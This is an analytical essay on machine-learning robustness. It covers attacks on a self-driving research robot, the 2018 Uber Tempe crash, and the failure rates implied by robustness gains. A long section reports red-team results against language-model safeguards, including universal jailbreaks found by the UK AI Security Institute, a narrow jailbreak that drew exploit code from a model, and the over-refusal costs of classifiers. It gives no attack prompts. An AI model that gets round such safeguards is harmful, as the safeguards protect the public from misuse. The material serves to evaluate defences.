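Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial car can access its internal systems to compare an attack on the model with an attack on the parts around it. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) made that comparison in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, using a small research robot that follows a track at one to two metres per second. A network uses each camera image to choose a point to steer towards, and a controller turns the wheels. The team ran each attack ten times, and each run had five undisturbed seconds and eight seconds of attack.

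Without an attack, the steering strayed from its normal value by an average of 0.018 on the robot's own scale. Changing the pixels in a single step raised the average to 0.27, and changing them in repeated small steps raised it to 0.42. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor gave 0.27. The largest average, 0.72, came from replacing the network's output on its way to the controller, an attack against which even a perfectly robust network would not help. That figure varied a great deal between runs, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the repeated pixel attack, so it is uncertain which of the two had the larger effect.

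Standard robust training might not have helped much against the pixel attacks either, because the stated limit on the change to each pixel was about 57 on a scale of 0 to 255, roughly seven times the limit in the main CIFAR-10 benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a robustly trained network, and they recorded steering but not collisions or lane departures. They also assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software, but an attacker with that much access could alter the steering directly and would have little reason to alter pixels.

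An attack can succeed without making the car drive badly. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a screen on the back of a vehicle, drove it ahead of the victim car, and changed the pattern on the screen according to how the victim responded. In simulation, they diverted the victim to a destination they chose on 34 of 39 routes. They also tried the method on a small model car. The victim obeyed traffic rules throughout, so a guard that checks only for collisions and traffic violations would probably have missed the attack.

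### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified the woman at each moment and what path it predicted for her.

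| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
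| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her well before the collision, but the software did not predict it until 1.2 seconds before impact. Whenever the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to begin, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it, so in neither case did it predict that she would cross the road.

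The label kept changing while the woman walked on, which looks like a failure of local robustness. Robust training aims to keep labels stable, but this label would have had to be correct as well. According to the NTSB, the software could predict that somebody would cross away from a crosswalk only if it steadily labelled that person a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and if it had labelled her a vehicle for the whole 5.6 seconds, it might well have kept predicting that she would move along the lane.

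We can't give the unstable labels and the other causes of the crash shares that add up to 100 percent, because changing any one of several things would probably have saved her. It is more useful to ask what each change would have done.

If the tracker had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, the changing labels would have mattered much less. Her movement across the road was the same under every label, and the software had more than three seconds to detect it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions.

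The software also delayed braking for a second after it detected an emergency, to allow time to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision entirely. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it began a gradual slowdown just before the car hit her at 39 mph. Removing the delay alone would have lowered the speed at impact only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the car was about 22 metres from her when the second began and the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking at once with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed would have lowered it to a little over 20 mph.

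Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. However, when a British testing organisation restaged the crash with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

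Finally, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and prevent the crash. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown inattention.

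Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber had also changed the tracker, the predicted paths and the braking rules, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition. The NTSB expected a system under development to mislabel objects, as the original software had, and faulted Uber for removing the safety layers that should have caught such errors.

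A more robust model might make its operator less likely to catch the failures that remain. The NTSB cites research showing that people who monitor an automated system are worse at noticing its failures when failures are rare, and a more robust model would fail less often. Nobody measured the size of this effect in Uber's cars.

### What the accident record leaves out

Unstable labels played a documented part in the fatal Tempe crash. Documented injuries from deliberate small changes to a model's input are much harder to find, and so are reliable counts of either kind of case.

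Uber's record shows why it is hard to count the crashes caused by a model's errors. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the company logged 37 other crashes and incidents while its test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. In two others, the test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, the latter after the operator had taken over. In the remaining two, a passer-by vandalised the test car. A rear-end crash can look like the other driver's mistake even when the test car braked for something that wasn't there. The summary doesn't give the reason for any braking, so we can't tell how many of the 25, if any, began with a wrong output from the model.

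Classifying crashes by probable cause also hides model errors. Each inquiry in the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* states a probable cause, and a count based on those statements would list Tempe under driver distraction. The NTSB likewise named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in 2018. The software's changing labels in Tempe are public only because somebody died and Uber handed over its data. Minor collisions don't lead to a table of the labels the software assigned in each tenth of a second.

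A clean record can also be weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier incidents was a collision with a pedestrian. Even if all those trips had taken place under the same conditions, the absence of such a collision would be compatible with a rate of one in every 17,000 trips. The software also kept changing, so the earlier trips only partly tested the version in use at the time of the crash.

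The best evidence on deliberate changes comes from outside driving. Most attacks in the research literature use the model's gradients, which show how to change the input to increase the model's error fastest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes work in which Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers and people from industry and could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same work and explains that someone trying to evade a company's network monitor can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query the model, while simple changes made blindly require no knowledge of the model and almost no effort.

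Catalogues of real attacks need careful reading because they can include demonstrations by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The tests on commercial cars by Wang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues are of this kind. They show that certain attacks are possible, but they are not records of people being harmed.

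The lack of known attackers is some evidence that deliberate changes on the road have been rare. Covering or removing a stop sign makes every make of car miss it, and human drivers too, whereas a printed pattern worked on one function of one car in four. As long as that remains true, making detectors withstand such patterns will prevent few accidents. This could change if cars came to rely on cameras with no attentive driver, or if somebody published a pattern that worked on most cars, and neither could be predicted from past records. Attacking chat services is already easier, since anyone with an account can reword a request as often as they like.

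## What tests of language-model safeguards show

Anyone who wants a chat service to help with a crime can keep rewording the request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer the developer meant to withhold, and red teams look for jailbreaks so that the developer can fix them. Experienced red teams usually find one eventually, so their results mostly measure how long the search takes. How much a longer search improves safety depends on what the developer does in the meantime.

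### The line between answers and refusals

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, but a chat service still has a decision boundary, which separates the requests it answers from those it refuses. Developers set part of this boundary by training the model to refuse certain requests. They set the rest with separate classifiers, often smaller language models, which read the request or the answer and can block it. These classifiers are guards because they can override the model.

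*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. The company wrote plain-English lists of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of both kinds that a language model wrote. One classifier reads the request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

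Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, much as moving the train sensor's boundary reduced missed obstacles but increased false alarms. Anthropic set the threshold for its Fable 5 model so that cybersecurity requests get through only if they look clearly safe. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk.

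Testing a chat service's safeguards differs from testing a picture classifier in two ways. Nobody has a good measure of the distance between two requests, so there is no natural ε, and researchers measure robustness by the effort needed to get past the safeguards. The right label may also depend on facts that are not in the text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another set of classifiers, notes that a topic such as cyber abuse includes both harmful and legitimate requests. A security engineer and a thief may type the same sentence, so a classifier that sees only the sentence can't always be right.

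### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. As with faking a road sign, one success is enough, and the chance of getting it within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
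| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, cutting p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, from 1 to 0.1 percent lowers the attacker's overall chance of success only from almost 100 percent to 63 percent. At 20 attempts, the same improvement lowers it from 18 to 2 percent. A more robust model therefore reduces the attacker's chance by a much larger proportion when something stops the attacker early.

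Without such a limit, the improvement delays the attacker, who needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100. At one attempt a minute, that takes about 17 hours instead of under two. The delay prevents harm only if the attacker gives up or the developer uses the time to close the account or repair the weakness.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses the time well. The developer checks users' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A ban after 20 suspicious requests would put the attacker in the table's first column if new accounts were hard to open. With 50 accounts, the attacker would again have 1,000 attempts.

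Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. If 1 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1 percent, but repeating one request a thousand times gains nothing. Difficulty varied between requests in Anthropic's tests. Of ten forbidden questions, testers got the model to answer the hardest in four of their reports and the easiest in more than 30. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed.

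The formula is least accurate after the first success. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most of the harmful requests in a field, so someone who finds one can expect it to work on their next request too. If they publish it, others can use it without having to search for one. Conversely, a fix can quickly reduce a method's success rate to zero.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their successors

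Sharma and colleagues offered testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguarded prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, although nine contained more than six.

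The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a deployed system. The result shows that classifiers can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but not whether they could do so while refusing few enough ordinary requests to be useful.

One reported attempt did seem to succeed, because a programming error let the service keep sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, since the classifier had correctly flagged the text.

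Anthropic then built a version for practical use and tested it with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. They also led the service to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and use 23.7 percent more computing power.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14 percent against one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier on the request cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding another on the answer cut it to 0.5 percent. The rate without safeguards was low because testers had often changed a question so much that even an unguarded answer did not count as harmful. Refusal training removed only about an eighth of the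 successes, and the classifiers removed nearly all the rest.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on the next three designs. The first judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The second runs a small classifier on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the third, the first check is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The table counts high-risk failures, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

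| System | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Answer judged with request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Internal check, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

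The latest design clearly costs less than the earlier one, but its improvement in robustness is less certain because the estimate rests on few failures. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. If the measured rates are accurate, a team that made 100,000 attempts would have an 85 percent chance of causing at least one high-risk failure in the earlier design and a 40 percent chance in the latest.

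Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the latest design. Only one of them found a high-risk failure, after 30 hours, and none got all eight questions answered. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answered against the second of the new designs either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A lack of successes may therefore reflect who did the testing as well as how strong the safeguard is.

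### How the effort to defeat safeguards has changed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks leading models with their developers' agreement. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer questions on biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one. At the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

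The fortyfold increase comes from comparing two different kinds of work, since the expert broke the first system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second. The increase may be larger for an attacker who can only use published methods, because there was none to copy for the second system. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, points out in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the attackers were also improving over the same period.

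Progress has been uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get past those against other harmful requests. More capable models were hardly more robust, and scores on a standard science test of capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards designed for particular harms.

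In 2026 the focus of testing moved to cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises OpenAI's safety document, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported. The seven hours recorded in 2025 was for biology, the most heavily defended field, so the six hours in 2026 does not show that safeguards had got worse.

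OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra itself more resistant to jailbreaks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The share that got past the model therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten of these attacks would have a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success against Sol and still a 59 percent chance against Astra. Besides refusals, OpenAI relies on classifiers, later review of conversations and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock.

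OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But the company expected its full set of safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it would like.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak in testing doesn't rule out narrower ones that still cause concern, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. Days after the launch, the US government shut off access to the model because of a narrower jailbreak. Amazon researchers had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code that exploited one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.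 Anthropic replied that the method gave access to no abilities unique to its most advanced models. It added a better classifier, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

Anthropic warned that the new safeguards in that repair would also flag more ordinary coding and debugging requests, according to The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The next version, Fable 5.1, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

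Tests by different groups are hard to compare, so the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

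A low figure on this scale is stronger evidence than a high one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, though the UK institute had produced one in six hours. OpenAI's later fixes may explain some of the difference, but the leaderboard's tests recombine known methods, and a skilled person can invent new ones.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

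All these tests assume that keeping the model from answering makes people safer. In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this assumption is mostly wrong. Whether an answer does harm usually depends on who has it and what they do with it, which is information the model doesn't have.

Their clearest example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. To refuse every such email, a model would have to refuse harmless emails too. Even a perfectly robust model would not prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

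Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the model's output, such as filters that scan incoming email. They also favour looking for misuse after it happens, because an investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account, whereas a model has to decide whether to refuse based on one conversation.

They make the same argument about biological weapons. They argue that the information is already on the internet and that the difficult steps are obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Most questions along the way are ordinary biology, so to guarantee that a model never helped, it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

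In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that many safeguards belong outside the model. But he thinks some belong in it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong to produce regardless of how they are used. A model that refuses to produce them prevents that harm directly.

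The gravity of a possible harm is another reason to refuse, even when the model can't tell who is asking. Suppose a model gets a million harmless questions on a narrow topic in virology for every one from a person who could kill 5,000 people, and a refusal would stop that person one time in a thousand. Refusing all these questions would save five lives on average. If each refusal took five minutes of a harmless user's time, users would lose about nine and a half years in total. These numbers are invented, but refusing would be worth it with any similar numbers. The same policy for emails would inconvenience users far more and prevent much smaller harms. So the argument from phishing doesn't carry over to weapons, because a safeguard against weapons can be worth having even if it isn't certain to work.

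Developers have since accepted much of the argument about context. Anthropic says in its account of its cyber safeguards that authorisation separates a legitimate security test from an attack, and it blocks such work on Fable 5 until it can better identify trustworthy users. This makes identity checks part of the safeguard. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the two traditions behind this disagreement. Researchers working on general models consider what a model might produce anywhere, while traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use.

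### From an answer to actual harm

Most tests count an attack as successful if the model complies, even if the answer is wrong or unusable. The UK institute warns that compliance may be a poor measure of risk because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. Scoring adds further errors. Sharma and colleagues graded answers against a list of expected details and concluded that many high-scoring answers were long rather than useful.

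Getting past a safeguard can also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25 percent. The model normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 percent under one method that evades the earlier classifiers and 49 percent under another. Developers can't count on this loss, however. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less, and the UK institute's universal jailbreaks gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

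How much a useful answer adds depends on what the person could have done without it. The institute found that the odds of writing a workable virology laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, that ratio would imply a success rate of about 34 percent in the group with the model. The result weakens the claim that models add little to what is online, though having a workable protocol is still far from having a weapon.

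Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of the remaining distance. Suppose a project has 50 steps and all must succeed. With full answers, each step works 95 percent of the time, and with half-detailed answers 50 percent. From their best tester's results, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60 percent of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, so a step works 77 percent of the time on average. The chance of completing the project falls from

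0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7 percent to 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002 percent,

a reduction of about 36,000 times. (Their own figure, a median from simulated projects, is about 100,000.) For a project of five steps, the reduction is less than threefold.

Nearly all of this protection comes from assuming that the steps are independent. If instead 60 percent of attackers had a method that got full answers at every step, and the others never got more than half-detailed ones, the average success per step would be the same. But 4.6 percent of attackers would complete the project, so the safeguards would cut the risk by less than half. This is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about single bad answers. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps depend on each other.

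Clymer and colleagues convert the red team's hours into an estimate of harm. In their calculation,

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t),

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance that a person who spends time t succeeds. The average is over how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards add the time spent evading them, so a person needs longer to reach the same chance of success. Subtracting the harm expected without the model gives the part that the model adds.

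Suppose a project takes ten weeks with a model without safeguards, and people's patience follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten weeks. About 37 percent of those who start will last long enough to finish. If safeguards add 20 weeks, only 5 percent will, which cuts the harm to about a seventh. If they add two days, the harm falls by about 3 percent. The value of a given number of red-team hours depends on how determined attackers are, and nobody has measured their determination well.

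A published jailbreak would remove the extra 20 weeks for everybody, but the harm would not rise at once, because projects already under way would still take time. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who repaired the safeguard or withdrew the model within one month would act in time. They concede that the argument is weak for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, because the damage could occur before any repair.

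The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what an attacker could find without it. On a draft scale by Anthropic, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw. The same output would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it needs an independent judge. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher published supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic itself examined them and found only general public information.

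An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can turn to another company's model that costs $58 to break. If that model is capable enough for the purpose, further work on Fable 5 prevents little harm. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for abilities that weaker models lack, but this benefit is temporary. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public, and in late 2025 the UK institute estimated that such models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The institute argues that the delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to prepare defences.

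## How a gain in robustness converts into fewer failures

Making a model more robust prevents a failure only if the inputs it newly handles correctly occur in use and nothing else in the system would have corrected the error. When changes to the inputs are accidental and no attacker is repeatedly trying to cause a failure, engineers can estimate how often both conditions hold, and therefore how many failures the added robustness prevents.

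### Adding up errors cell by cell

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives in use. It extends Zhao and colleagues' method, which weights robustness by the operational profile. The main worked example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, so all possible inputs fit in a square. The classifier sorts them into two classes, which might stand for red and green lights.

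1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same right label. The team based the size on the closest points with different labels and chose a side of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the chance that the next input falls in each cell. The team used kernel density estimation, the method that Zhang and Sun applied to CIFAR-10.
3. Estimate the chance of an error within each cell by drawing random points from it and counting the wrong labels.
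4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products.

If wᵢ is the chance that an input falls in cell i, and eᵢ the chance of an error there, then

chance of an error in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ.

The same improvement can therefore prevent many more errors in one part of the square than in another. Suppose 90 percent of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and 10 percent in cells with an error rate of 5 percent. The chance of an error in use is then 0.59 percent. Halving the error rate in the error-prone cells lowers it to 0.34 percent, but halving the rate in the other cells lowers it only to 0.545 percent. A developer can also count only the dangerous errors, such as a red light labelled green.

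A wider margin can reduce failures by different amounts, as it does for two pictures that Dong and colleagues examined. Each picture's cell contains every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than 0.3 of its range (for the handwritten digit) or 0.1 (for the CIFAR-10 picture).

| Picture | Training | Smallest change found that causes an error | Chance of an error within the cell |
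|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | Ordinary | 0.315 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Handwritten digit | Adversarial | 0.791 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| CIFAR-10 picture | Ordinary | 0.019 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 picture | Adversarial | 0.215 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Adversarial training more than doubled the digit's margin but prevented practically no errors, because random changes of this size almost never caused errors even without it. For the CIFAR-10 picture, it removed a 42 percent chance of error.

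### Results for whole networks and two robots

Dong and colleagues then applied the method to whole data sets, including two more sets of points in a square, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Training | Errors on the test set | Calculated chance of an error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | Ordinary | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | Ordinary | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | Ordinary | 0.79% | 0.52% |
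| MNIST digits | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST digits | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on the test set but cut the calculated chance of an error by more than two thirds. The test pictures are clean, while the calculation assumes that every pixel value varies at random by up to a tenth of its range, which makes a very grainy picture. The robust network would make fewer errors than the ordinary one in heavy noise, but probably more with a camera in good light, which produces much cleaner pictures.

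The case studies with robots also had mixed results. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle used the detector YOLO v3 to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision from 91.7 to 85.4 percent, but Dong and colleagues report that it reduced the calculated chance of an error.

They also trained the same kind of detector to recognise five traffic signs for a real wheeled robot. Adversarial training lowered average precision from 98.8 to 80.1 percent, and the team concluded that the training may have made the robot less reliable. Precision barely changed for the "cross" sign but fell from 99.0 to 52.0 percent for the one-way sign, so a robot that often had to obey one-way signs would fare much worse than expected from the average.

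### Where the calculation can go wrong

For the sparse points, the calculated chance of an error is about a tenth of the error rate on the test set. If the collected data represent actual use, as the method assumes, the test set measures the same quantity directly, and the calculation is far too low. The most likely cause is how the method labels empty cells. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the classifier's most common answer there as correct, so it counts no errors if the classifier is wrong throughout the cell. This explanation fits the results for the dense points, where fewer cells are empty and the two figures are much closer.

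The published margin of error does not reveal the problem. For the sparse points, the upper bound is 0.832 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.829 percent. The variance in the same table would imply a bound of about 1.6 percent, which is still far below 8 percent. The published bound may be lower because the team used the variance where the formula needs its square root.

The operational profile is hard to obtain. Developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every class, even when some classes are rare in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or updating the profile during operation. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any calculated failure rate is an approximation.

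An error in the profile can matter more than a large gain in robustness. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would get about 13 percent of them wrong, compared with 41 percent if the proportions were reversed.

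The number of cells is a problem for any input as large as a picture. Splitting the range of each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers in two would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture, in the underwater case from 196,608 numbers to eight, and estimate the profile in the compressed space. They then check a random sample of neighbourhoods around pictures already collected. A scene unlike any collected picture has no neighbourhood in the sample, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk, even though a model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar scenes.

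The method is more reliable when each input contains fewer numbers. Dong and colleagues tested it on a medical model that uses 11 measurements to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in a cancer patient. The result agreed with a count of errors in 100,000 random samples. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumptions about which inputs occur, because both methods used the same ones.

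### From a system's target to a tolerable miss rate

The cell method starts with a trained model and calculates a failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) instead starts with the failure rate allowed for a system and calculates the error rate allowed for its model. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

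A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The sign detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, a neural network examines 12 camera images. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

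chance of missing the sign = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some room for error.

A target of 0.02 percent for the system thus becomes a target of 10 percent for the model, which is much easier to test. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent test images would be enough to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. But the easier target depends on misses being independent.

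| Images missed | Signs missed if misses are independent | Signs missed if the network misses all 12 images or none |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 0.02% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.00005% | 5% |

Robust training that halves the share of missed images cuts missed signs by a factor of about 100 if misses are independent, but only by half if they always occur together. Real approaches to a sign fall somewhere between, as with the stop signs in simulated driving. Until somebody measures how strongly misses cluster, the gain in robustness per image is a poor guide to the gain per sign.

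Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must test the finished detector on real sequences. That test is essential because a detector could meet the 10 percent requirement exactly and still miss one sign in ten.

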